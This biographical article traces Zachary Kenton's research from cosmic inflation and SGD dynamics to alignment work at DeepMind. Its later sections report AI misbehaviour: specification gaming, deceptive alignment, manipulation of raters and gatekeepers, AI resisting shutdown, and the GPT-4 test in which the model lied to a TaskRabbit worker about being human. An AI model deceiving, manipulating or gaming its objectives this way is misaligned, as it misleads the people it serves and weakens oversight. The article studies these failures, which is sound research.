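# Zachary Kenton: from theoretical physics to AI alignment at Google DeepMind

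## Physics, Montreal and Oxford, to 2019

Zachary (Zac) Kenton is a research scientist in AI safety at Google DeepMind. He studied mathematics at the University of Cambridge and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Queen Mary University of London, with a thesis titled *Inflation* (2017). He also worked as a data scientist at ASI Data Science, visited the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) under the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and was a research assistant to Owain Evans at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. From 2018 to 2019 he was a postdoctoral researcher with Yarin Gal in the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). His OATML member page lists technical AI safety as his main interest at that time. He then joined DeepMind.

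Kenton moved into AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do, or try to do, what people want. Most of the systems it studies are neural networks, functions with very many adjustable parameters. Training a network means changing those parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.

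### Cosmic inflation

Most cosmologists think the universe went through inflation, a period of accelerating expansion, in its first instants. Inflation would explain why parts of the sky look so alike even though, in the standard big bang model, light could never have travelled between them. In the simplest version, a single field fills space, and its energy drives the expansion while the field slides slowly down a nearly flat slope called its potential. The expansion stretches quantum fluctuations in the field to astronomical size, and these become the slightly warmer and cooler patches of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the big bang. Fluctuations in gravity become gravitational waves, which leave a pattern in the polarisation of that radiation.

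Physicists had found it hard to get gravitational waves strong enough to observe out of string theory. Kenton and Thomas (2014), in *D-brane Potentials in the Warped Resolved Conifold and Natural Inflation*, built a model that produces them. It belongs to a family known as natural inflation, in which the potential is a cosine:

$$V(\sigma) = \Lambda^4\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\sigma}{f}\right)\right]$$

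Here $\sigma$ is the field, $\Lambda$ sets the energy scale, and the decay constant $f$ sets how far the field travels from crest to trough. A signal large enough to observe requires $f$ to be about five reduced Planck masses (the Planck mass is the natural unit of mass in quantum gravity). In earlier string models, $\sigma$ was mostly a closed-string axion, a type of field whose $f$ is generically below the Planck mass.

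Kenton and Thomas instead used the position of a D-brane, a membrane-like object that can move in the extra dimensions of string theory. In their model, $\sigma$ is an angle that gives the brane's location near the tip of a funnel-shaped region, or throat. They first tried a brane with three spatial dimensions, but reaching the required decay constant $f$ would have made the throat far shorter than its natural length scale, and the calculation assumed a long throat. A brane with five spatial dimensions worked. Two of the five wrap around a closed surface in the hidden space, and $f$ is then multiplied by a factor from the warping of spacetime, which is strongest at the tip. This raises $f$ without requiring so many wrappings that the brane's weight would distort the surrounding geometry.

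Kenton and Thomas showed that string theory can accommodate such a signal under certain conditions. They assumed that some other mechanism, perhaps in another throat, holds the sizes and shapes of the extra dimensions steady. They also had to set one coefficient to about $10^{-5}$ to keep the brane at the right depth, which they conceded was "a bit of fine-tuning".

Kenton's next papers, with David Mulryne of Queen Mary, were about telling one inflating field from several. The place to look is in the correlations among three waves in the primordial ripples, whose strength physicists express as a number, $f_{\rm NL}$. The informative case is the "squeezed" one, in which one wave is much longer than the other two. For a single field, Juan Maldacena had found that $f_{\rm NL}$ in this limit depends only on the spectral index $n_s$, which measures how the strength of the ripples varies with wavelength:

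$$f_{\rm NL} \approx \frac{5}{12}(1 - n_s)$$

With $n_s \approx 0.965$ this gives $(5/12) \times 0.035$, or about 0.015. Kenton and Mulryne (2015) explain in *The squeezed limit of the bispectrum in multi-field inflation* that the relation holds for every single-field model that starts in the usual vacuum state and settles onto a stable course, whatever the shape of its potential. A detection clearly above 0.015 would rule out all of these models.

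With several fields there is no such universal relation, and theorists have to calculate each model's prediction. The existing formulas relied on the assumption that the three waves had crossed the horizon (loosely, the distance beyond which space expands away faster than light) at roughly the same time during inflation. This is a poor assumption when the waves differ greatly in length. By Kenton and Mulryne's figures, future observations would reach wavelength ratios of about 3,000 with the Euclid space telescope and more than 100 million with certain distortions in the spectrum of the microwave background.

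Their remedy was to keep track of what the fields do in between. They defined a matrix

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{\partial \phi_i^{(3)}}{\partial \phi_j^{(1)}}$$

whose entries give the change in field $i$, when the shortest wave crosses the horizon, that results from a small nudge to field $j$ when the longest one crosses. If the fields barely move in the interval, $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix and the correction disappears. In a worked example with a second light field, a "curvaton", the new formula differed from the old ones by about 20% at large separations. The example is an illustration and not a candidate for the real universe: to make the effect visible they gave the two fields equal masses, which spoiled the agreement with the measured $n_s$.

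Kenton and Mulryne (2016), in *The Separate Universe Approach to Soft Limits*, extended the method to correlations among any number of waves. A long wave slightly shifts the background on which the short ones later evolve, so the correlation depends on how strongly the short waves respond to the shift. They expressed this dependence in diagrams, with rules for reading a formula off each one, and derived an infinite series of inequalities between correlations of different orders.

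### Montreal: noise in training

Kenton's first machine learning paper, *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton et al., 2017), used methods from physics. It treated the training of a neural network much like the motion of a particle rolling downhill under random kicks. Kenton and Stanisław Jastrzębski contributed equally, and Bengio was a co-author.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training method. Each step takes a small random batch of $S$ examples and moves the parameters in a direction that would lower the loss on that batch. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of the move. The direction is noisy because the batch is a sample. Training can end in many minima of the loss, and researchers had argued that wide ones, where the loss rises slowly on all sides, tend to give networks that do better on new data. Earlier experiments had linked large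 batches to sharp minima and worse results. Jastrzębski and colleagues argued that it was wrong to focus on batch size alone.

Their argument runs as follows. Averaging over $S$ examples divides the variance of the noise by $S$, so each step is the true downhill step plus a random kick of size proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{S}$. This is what one gets by chopping a continuous random process into time steps of length $\eta$:

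$$d\theta = -g(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{S}}\,R(\theta)\,dW$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient of the loss, $dW$ for random noise and $R$ for the shape of that noise. Learning rate and batch size enter the equation only as the ratio $\eta/S$. A learning rate of 0.001 with batches of 128 gives the same ratio as 0.005 with batches of 640, about $7.8 \times 10^{-6}$, so training should follow nearly the same course. When the team trained an image classifier both ways, the learning curves were very similar.

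To connect the ratio to width, they assumed that the loss near the end of training looks like a quadratic bowl with its bottom at zero, and that the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the bowl. The expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}(L) = \frac{\eta}{4S}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where a smaller trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ means a wider minimum. At equal loss, a ratio five times as large goes with a trace one fifth the size.

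The experimental results went in the same direction. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, higher ratios of learning rate to batch size were associated with flatter minima and better accuracy on held-out images. The team also replaced a quarter or half of the labels in a set of handwritten digits with random ones and trained networks until they had memorised the labels. Networks trained with more noise in their updates still did better on clean data. The paper also shows that the equivalence has limits. When learning rate and batch size are both multiplied by too large a factor, the curves no longer match, and this happens at smaller factors when the dataset is small.

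Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, accepted the ratio as a main factor but found that the exact three-factor relation may not hold outside the special case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered. A follow-up to the Jastrzębski paper, *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018), presented at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reported that SGD's steps line up with the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and are often too long for that curvature, so that a step in those directions alone would on average raise the loss.

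### Oxford: danger in unfamiliar places

At Oxford, Kenton's work on how training carries over to new situations focused on safety. An RL agent can learn about a danger in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, but nobody can simulate every situation it will meet. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos, Evans and Gal (2019) studied what happens when the number of training environments is limited. They trained agents on a fixed set of environments and then tested them, with no further learning, on unseen ones drawn from the same distribution.

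The first test bed was a gridworld, a simple map of squares. The agent had to get around walls to a green goal without stepping into red lava, and it uncovered the map only as it moved. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each possible action (its Q-value) and take the action with the highest estimate. In the workshop abstract, which OATML reproduces, the authors report that standard agents did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new environments, even after performing near-optimally in 1,000 training environments.

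They then tried two modest repairs, which Kenton, Filos and Gal described in a blog post, *Poor generalization can be dangerous in RL!* (OATML, 2019):

- An ensemble of nine networks, whose Q-values they averaged before choosing an action. A single network may wrongly give a high value to a step into the lava. The average is less likely to, because the other eight probably do not share the mistake.
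- A blocker, which is a separate classifier that they trained to recognise dangerous actions. If it put the chance of catastrophe for the chosen action above 50%, it vetoed the action.

Both led to fewer catastrophes, even with few training environments, without reducing the share of maps that the agents solved. But catastrophes still happened, and a gridworld is a very forgiving test, since the lava is always exactly one step away when the agent has to avoid it.

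In CoinRun, a harder platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, averaging over an ensemble of five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. The OATML post gives a plausible explanation, though the researchers only suspected it was right. A jump that ends in lava can take about five steps to get there, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air, so safety depends on a coherent run of actions. An average over several agents may favour one agent's plan at one step and another's at the next.

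The ensemble was somewhat useful for warning of danger. The researchers combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' estimates of future reward to predict whether a catastrophe was close enough that a human should step in. The standard deviation, which measures how much the agents disagreed, improved predictions one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less with 200 training levels, and less for predictions ten steps ahead, which is a limitation because a human needs the longer warning.

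Later researchers studied different versions of the problem. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, let agents keep learning in the new environment while avoiding risky actions, and recorded fewer failures than with standard adaptation methods. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun to show a different failure. An agent had always found the coin at the end of the level, and when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often skipped it. Kenton returned to safe RL in 2022, at DeepMind, in work that used human feedback.

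### Oxford: knowing when to ask a doctor

An alarm based on disagreement works only if a network's uncertainty is reliable. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning study how to make it so, and they usually tested their methods on small tabular datasets with 4 to 16 input variables. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) proposed a more realistic test in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. Kenton was the fifth of nine authors, and he later worked again with the second, Sebastian Farquhar, at DeepMind.

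Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cost diabetic patients their sight. The benchmark has 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images of retinas, and a model must decide whether each shows the disease at a moderate or worse stage. It must also rank its answers by uncertainty, so that the least certain cases can go to a doctor. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction:

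$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

The sum runs over the two possible answers. The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the model gives each answer a probability of one half, and falls to 0.06 when it gives one answer a probability of 99%.

If the uncertainty estimates are useful, accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the doctor takes more of the doubtful ones. The team compared four Bayesian or ensemble methods with two controls. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with a random part switched off each time, and averages the answers. A deep ensemble averages several networks trained separately. Mean-field variational inference learns a bell curve for each parameter instead of a single value. The fourth method is an ensemble of dropout networks. The controls were a plain network, which relies on its own output probability, and random referral. For a harder test, the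 team applied the models to images from India, which came from a different population and were taken with different equipment.

Accuracy in per cent, from Filos and colleagues:

| Method | No referral | 30% referred | 50% referred | 50% referred, Indian images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
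| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Plain network | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 76.9 |

Without referral, the methods score practically the same, and none is impressive, because only 19.2% of the test images show the disease at the relevant stage and a program that called every eye healthy would score 80.8%. When they refer half the cases to a doctor, the best method gains seven points and the plain network gains two. On the Indian images, the plain network's confidence was hardly a better guide than chance. Gaps of about a point, such as the one between the top two methods at 50% referral, are within the standard errors.

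A 2016 comparison on the small datasets had ranked mean-field variational inference well above Monte Carlo dropout. Filos and colleagues found the reverse order in their own comparison and took this as a sign that researchers had been tuning methods to toy problems. The evidence for that is mixed, because the paper also tabulates newer results on nine of the small datasets, and mean-field variational inference ranks first on only one by log-likelihood, the usual measure of probabilistic fit. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect weak tuning in the older comparison rather than the size of the datasets.

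Gal and other colleagues kept the medical task in a successor to this first version, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), which they presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022) cites both versions.

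## First years at DeepMind and the alignment of language agents, 2020–2022

OATML records that Kenton joined DeepMind's AGI safety team after the Oxford postdoc, but gives no date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He was there by 21 April 2020, when DeepMind published the blog post *Specification gaming*, with Kenton as the seventh of nine authors. Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported collecting around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down.

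Such cases result from misspecification, a designer's mistake in stating the task. A better learning algorithm can make matters worse by finding a loophole that a weaker one would miss. Asking people to judge the results, instead of writing a formula for the reward, avoids some mistakes but introduces others. When researchers used human feedback to teach a simulated hand to grasp an object, it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluator.

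### Learning from people

Kenton's first DeepMind paper listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, December 2020). It describes agents trained to follow instructions and answer questions in the "Playroom", a set of simulated rooms full of toys and furniture. The paper credits Kenton with work on the evaluation models and with running and analysing experiments.

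The agents learned mainly by imitation, because human feedback is of little use early in training. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judge must watch about 1,000 attempts to find one success to reward. The team instead recorded 610,608 short games in which one person gave an instruction and another carried it out. Human raters judged that an agent trained only to copy the recorded actions succeeded 20% of the time. Interactive training and extra learning objectives raised this to 57%, compared with more than 90% for people.

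Rating by hand is slow, so the team also trained a network to predict from an episode whether people would call it a success. In the human games used for this, 93% of episodes were successes, so a network that always predicted success would have been right that often. The team therefore averaged the network's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, a measure on which always predicting success scores 50%. Their network scored 82% on human games but only 62% on the best agent's. Yet its estimates of each agent's overall success rate followed the human ratings closely ($R^2 = 0.923$), so it was useful for comparing agents but much less reliable for judging a single episode. Its errors would matter if researchers used its predictions as a reward, as the team hoped to do, because an agent could learn to exploit them.

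At Oxford, Kenton's agents had learned about lava by stepping into it in simulation. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, worked on the case where there is no simulator and nobody can write a formula for danger. Kenton was the fourth of six authors. They used a method called ReQueST, which until then had only worked in simple two-dimensional tasks. Their agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge, and the training went as follows:

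1. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay away from the edge. From the recordings, the researchers trained a network to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. This network served as a learned simulator.
2. The simulator generated clips of random behaviour, including dangerous behaviour. For each clip a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.
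3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the curves. To expose its mistakes, they generated new clips that it scored very high or very low, and had a contractor judge those as well. The two rounds of feedback took 10 hours.
4. Only then did the agent act in the arena itself. It simulated 128 random courses of action, each 100 steps long, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 steps and planned again.

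ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard RL, where the agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. The ReQueST agent was worse at the task, eating two apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

In a second version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high whatever else it did, and barely performed the task. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do it. But the human feedback also had a loophole, because the curves rewarded being close to an apple. The best strategy would have been to walk up to one and stand there, so the researchers had to program a bonus for eating it. The method also depends on people recognising danger, and Rahtz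 and colleagues warned that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

### Why study systems that only write?

In March 2021 Kenton published his first DeepMind paper as lead author. His five co-authors included Tom Everitt, who used causal models to study the incentives of AI systems, and Geoffrey Irving, who in 2018 had proposed debate as a way to supervise AI.

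Most earlier work on AI safety concerned "delegate agents", such as cleaning robots, which act on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper from 2016, had put little weight on harm from systems that only speak or make recommendations. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues challenged this view in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They defined a language agent as a machine learning system that acts only by producing text. Their main example was the large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of web text to predict the next word. OpenAI's GPT-3 had recently shown how capable such a model could be.

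Kenton and colleagues gave several reasons for working on language agents first. Language models were improving fast, and companies can release software more quickly than robots. A system that can only write has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, so it should be easier to contain. People should also find an explanation in words easier to follow than a robot's movements, provided training gives the system a reason to explain itself truthfully. A 2012 paper on "Oracle AI" had already studied a confined machine that only answers questions, but assumed the machine was at least as intelligent as a human. Kenton and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their discussion also covered existing systems.

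They also distinguished four problems that are all called alignment. A system that summarises reports and is rewarded when readers rate its summaries highly can illustrate them.

- **Behaviour alignment** is about what the system does. It requires summaries that really are what people want.
- **Intent alignment** is about what the system is trying to do. A summariser that tries to be accurate but misunderstands a table has made an honest mistake. Nobody knew how to define "trying" mathematically for an AI system, and asking the system would not settle the matter, because the answer might be untrue.
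- **Incentive alignment** is about what the system could gain by influencing along the way. If flattery raises ratings, the summariser has an incentive to flatter its readers. Everitt and others had studied such incentives with causal influence diagrams, graphs that connect an agent's decisions to the things they affect and to its reward.
- **Inner alignment** is about whether the system has learned a different objective from the one used in training, so that the two come apart on unfamiliar reports. In the worst case the system meets the training objective only as a means to another goal, which is called deceptive alignment.

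The distinction between trying and succeeding also appeared in how DeepMind divided its alignment work. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) described an Alignment Team that studied failures of intent, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' wishes, and a Scalable Alignment Team that worked on getting systems to carry out human intentions in complex situations.

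All four problems leave open whose wishes count. Kenton and colleagues cited work by Gabriel, a co-author, who had compared possible targets such as a person's instructions, preferences and well-being, and concluded that societal values might be best.

### How the task goes wrong

Kenton and colleagues traced misspecification to three places. The first is the training data. Text from the web is full of bias and factual errors, and a model that learns to predict it will reproduce them. The researchers also expected text written by language models to spread on the web and end up in later training data, making models more confident in their own mistakes.

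The training process can also be flawed, whatever the data. Suppose a question-answering system makes a forecast, people act on it, and the system is then rewarded for being right. It can learn to give self-fulfilling answers. The choice of algorithm matters too, since an agent trained with one standard RL method learns to ignore the possibility of being interrupted, while an agent trained with another does not.

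Finally, designers may fail to specify what a system should do in new conditions. When a programmer asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered as if the question made sense. Another experimenter added to the prompt some examples of sensible replies to nonsense, which worked for this question but not for many others. This is a designer's mistake only in a loose sense, since nobody can list every situation in advance. Kenton and others later treated one such failure, goal misgeneralization, as a separate category.

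Language agents can also game their objectives. In one experiment, a system that wrote summaries for a learned reward model eventually got high scores from the model but low ones from human readers. In another, two negotiating agents that were rewarded for successful deals, and not penalized for unreadable language, developed a language that people could not understand.

### Deception and manipulation

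For deception, Kenton and colleagues adapted a definition from biology. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki had used it for animal signals in 2005. An AI system deceives a person if

1. the person registers some signal Y from the system, which may be the withholding of a signal;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is false.

Kenton and colleagues added the part about withholding because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them, whereas rival animals do not expect this of each other. The definition covers white lies and does not require any intention to mislead, which would be hard to establish for a machine. It does require a benefit, such as higher reward, which separates deception from error.

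A later case shows how the definition works. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) recounts a test of GPT-4 from OpenAI's documentation. Following a prompt, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. In its written reasoning, the model said that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker helped. Y is the message, and X is the claim that a person with poor eyesight sent it. X is false, and helping would have been appropriate if X were true.

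The benefit is harder to identify. Kenton and colleagues thought this would be easier with AI than with animals, because designers know what objective they trained a system on. But this exchange was a test, with no reward for a solved CAPTCHA. Calling it deception requires inferring from the model's behaviour that its goal was to get the puzzle solved. The definition allows that inference, but the judgement then depends on interpreting the behaviour, much as it does with animals.

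Manipulation has a similar definition. The person again registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits the system, but the response must come about in at least one of three ways: the communication bypasses the person's rational deliberation, it leaves the person with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or the system pressures the person by attaching a penalty to refusal. A chatbot that threatens to stop talking unless the user does as it suggests would meet the last condition without lying. Kenton and colleagues admitted that the definition is very broad. It may cover a joke that depends on a brief false belief, or a frightening picture of what smoking does to the lungs. They preferred to flag too many cases and then decide which were harmful.

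Kenton and his co-authors worried most about two kinds of manipulation. A system might influence the people who rate it to get better ratings, or it might persuade a human gatekeeper to give it access to the internet or to machinery. Having one person talk to the system and another rate it might reduce the first risk. They also hoped that debate between two AI systems would expose lies, but conceded that a system rewarded for being convincing might still lie, because a simple lie can be easier to believe than a complicated truth.

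### When language models use tools

In 2021, the paper had little evidence that text alone can do serious harm. It included measurements of bias in language models and a trial in which doctors found that GPT-3, used as a chatbot for patients, answered a question about suicide by recommending it. The GPT-4 test supports the claim more directly, since the model used words to get a person to do something it could not do itself. But the stakes were small, and the testers had told the model to enlist a worker.

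The argument that language agents are easier to contain has held up less well. It assumed that they could only write, but developers now routinely connect language models to tools that run code, search the web or operate other software. Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, which would have been called a delegate agent in 2021. They warn that such a system could use its tools to seize resources or to stop people from switching it off. Kenton and colleagues had said that the distinction between language agents and delegate agents was fuzzy, because somebody could connect a language agent's output to a machine. They had also feared that an agent would persuade its gatekeeper to release it, but developers gave models access to tools without such persuasion, because tools make the systems more useful.

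Some writers still expect systems built around language models to be safer than the alternatives. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* uses "language agents" in a newer sense, for architectures that include a language model, and estimates that they reduce the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI by about a factor of ten. The estimate is based on argument and does not assume that the agents lack tools.

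The evidence on explanation is mixed. GPT-4 wrote out its plan to deceive in plain English, which a robot's movements could not have revealed. But the testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and the worker saw only the false reply. Gabriel and colleagues therefore recommend research on the internal mechanisms of models, as well as training methods in which people give feedback on each step of the reasoning, not only the answer.

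### The reports on wider harms

Kenton and colleagues had deliberately left out malicious use, job losses and the unequal distribution of benefits, which do not come from a designer's mistake. A much larger DeepMind report from December 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021), covered these and other risks. It listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like chatbots, and the effects of automation, unequal access and energy use. Kenton, Irving and Gabriel were among its 23 authors.

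The report marks each risk as either observed or anticipated, and traces it to an origin, which may suggest a remedy. For example, a model can leak private data that was in its training set, so developers can remove such data before training. But remedies can conflict. Measures against toxic language may make a model work less well for some social groups. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to *Alignment of Language Agents* for some of them.

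*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from many earlier frameworks, used the 2022 version of the classification as the starting point for its own categories. The stated reasons were that this line of work was among the most cited in the review, covered areas common to other frameworks and had been updated several times.

Kenton also co-wrote the April 2024 report on AI assistants with 56 others, which covers subjects from privacy to economic impact. Its safety chapter cites the 2021 paper for examples of specification gaming in language models. For example, a model rewarded for reproducing inaccurate text may produce falsehoods to earn reward. That same month, Kenton, Everitt and 18 others returned to AI's influence on people's beliefs and choices in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which dblp lists with Seliem El-Sayed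 as first author.

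## What counts as an agent, and how its goals go wrong, 2022–2023

Everitt and others used causal influence diagrams to study incentives. Whoever draws one must decide beforehand which parts of the system make decisions and what those decisions are for, and a mistake can invalidate the safety analysis. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed experiments to identify both. Kenton was the first author, and Everitt and Farquhar were among the co-authors. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023.

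Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. An earlier formal definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, counted a system as an agent if an objective gives a compact description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues objected that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

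### A mouse, some cheese and some ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The method goes as follows:

1. Draw the causal graph. The mouse's choice $D$ affects its position $X$, which affects whether it gets the cheese, $U$.
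2. Give each of these variables a "mechanism" variable, which controls how it depends on its causes. The three mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness $p$ and the cheese distribution $q$.
3. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see what responds. At first, going right wins the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the odds reverse, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The same happens if $p$ falls to 0.25. Arrows therefore run from both mechanisms to the decision rule.
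4. Cut links to find out what the mouse is after. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Its response to the cheese distribution passes this test, because nothing in the graph lies downstream of the cheese. That response disappears only when the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up.
5. An arrow that behaves like the one from the cheese is called terminal. It starts at the mechanism of a goal and ends at the mechanism of a decision, so $U$ is the goal and $D$ the decision.

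Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally and that experimenters can change each mechanism in a way the agents can respond to. One assumption fails when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, and the procedure then labels them as a single agent.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, RL training counts as an agent, but the resulting policy generally does not, because it stays fixed after training. Kenton and colleagues regarded this as an insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process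 that creates them.

They also used the method to correct earlier work. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, and had concluded that it would then have no incentive to shift people's opinions. But developers commonly build such a model from past clicks. In that case, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and so the recommender's policy. The system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Unlike the original diagram, the one with mechanisms shows whether developers built the user model this way.

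### Can anyone run the experiment?

Kenton also presented the paper in a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. A reader called Algon asked how much computation the method needs. Kenton had not considered this in detail, but thought the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test grows at that rate. For each pair, the basic procedure in the paper may also have to try every combination of settings of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows much faster. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and up to 256 combinations for each.

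Kenton pointed out that faster algorithms exist for systems that meet certain conditions, and suggested merging variables when the computation would take too long. He had no results on merging. He expected that it would not change whether the graph contains an agent, but could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions and goals. The paper says more cautiously that the level of detail "may have an impact on whether agents are discovered".

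Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on causal diagrams, raised a more basic problem. The method works only after someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, and a physical system does not come with that division. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have right answers. Everitt replied that the division follows when the same situation repeats many times, because the mechanisms stay fixed within each round. He thought a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so a mechanism need not stay fixed even within one round.

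Everitt said that the work's main value was to clarify concepts, and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms existed. When a reader noted that the paper itself mentions experiments on real systems, he conceded that he had put this slightly too strongly, but maintained that an experiment that is possible in principle can still discipline people's thinking. His reading of the paper seems right. It offers a good test of a diagram already proposed, and the recommender case shows that such tests can find real mistakes, but it does not offer a way to detect agents in an unfamiliar system. A later version of the abstract adds that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

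### The right reward and the wrong goal

In specification gaming, the designer specifies the objective incorrectly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) showed that a system can learn an unintended goal even when the objective is correct. Rohin Shah and Vikrant Varma, Kenton's colleagues on DeepMind's alignment team, led the project, and Kenton was the last of seven authors.

Two policies can score equally well in training but act differently in a new situation. The training scores give no reason to prefer the intended policy, so which one the system learns depends on chance and on which solutions the learning algorithm tends to find. Shah and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when the system could still do the intended task in the new situation but competently does something else. Their definition does not require the system to have desires or an internal representation of a goal.

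Their running example came from another DeepMind project. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often shared the arena with an expert bot that did so, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past all the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. This was also a failure to generalise, but it did not involve a wrong goal and did less damage.

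The other example involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which the computer works out an expression such as $x + y - 3$ after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher performed well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a question first. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a blog post that Kenton co-wrote, used this case to show that the problem can also occur outside RL.

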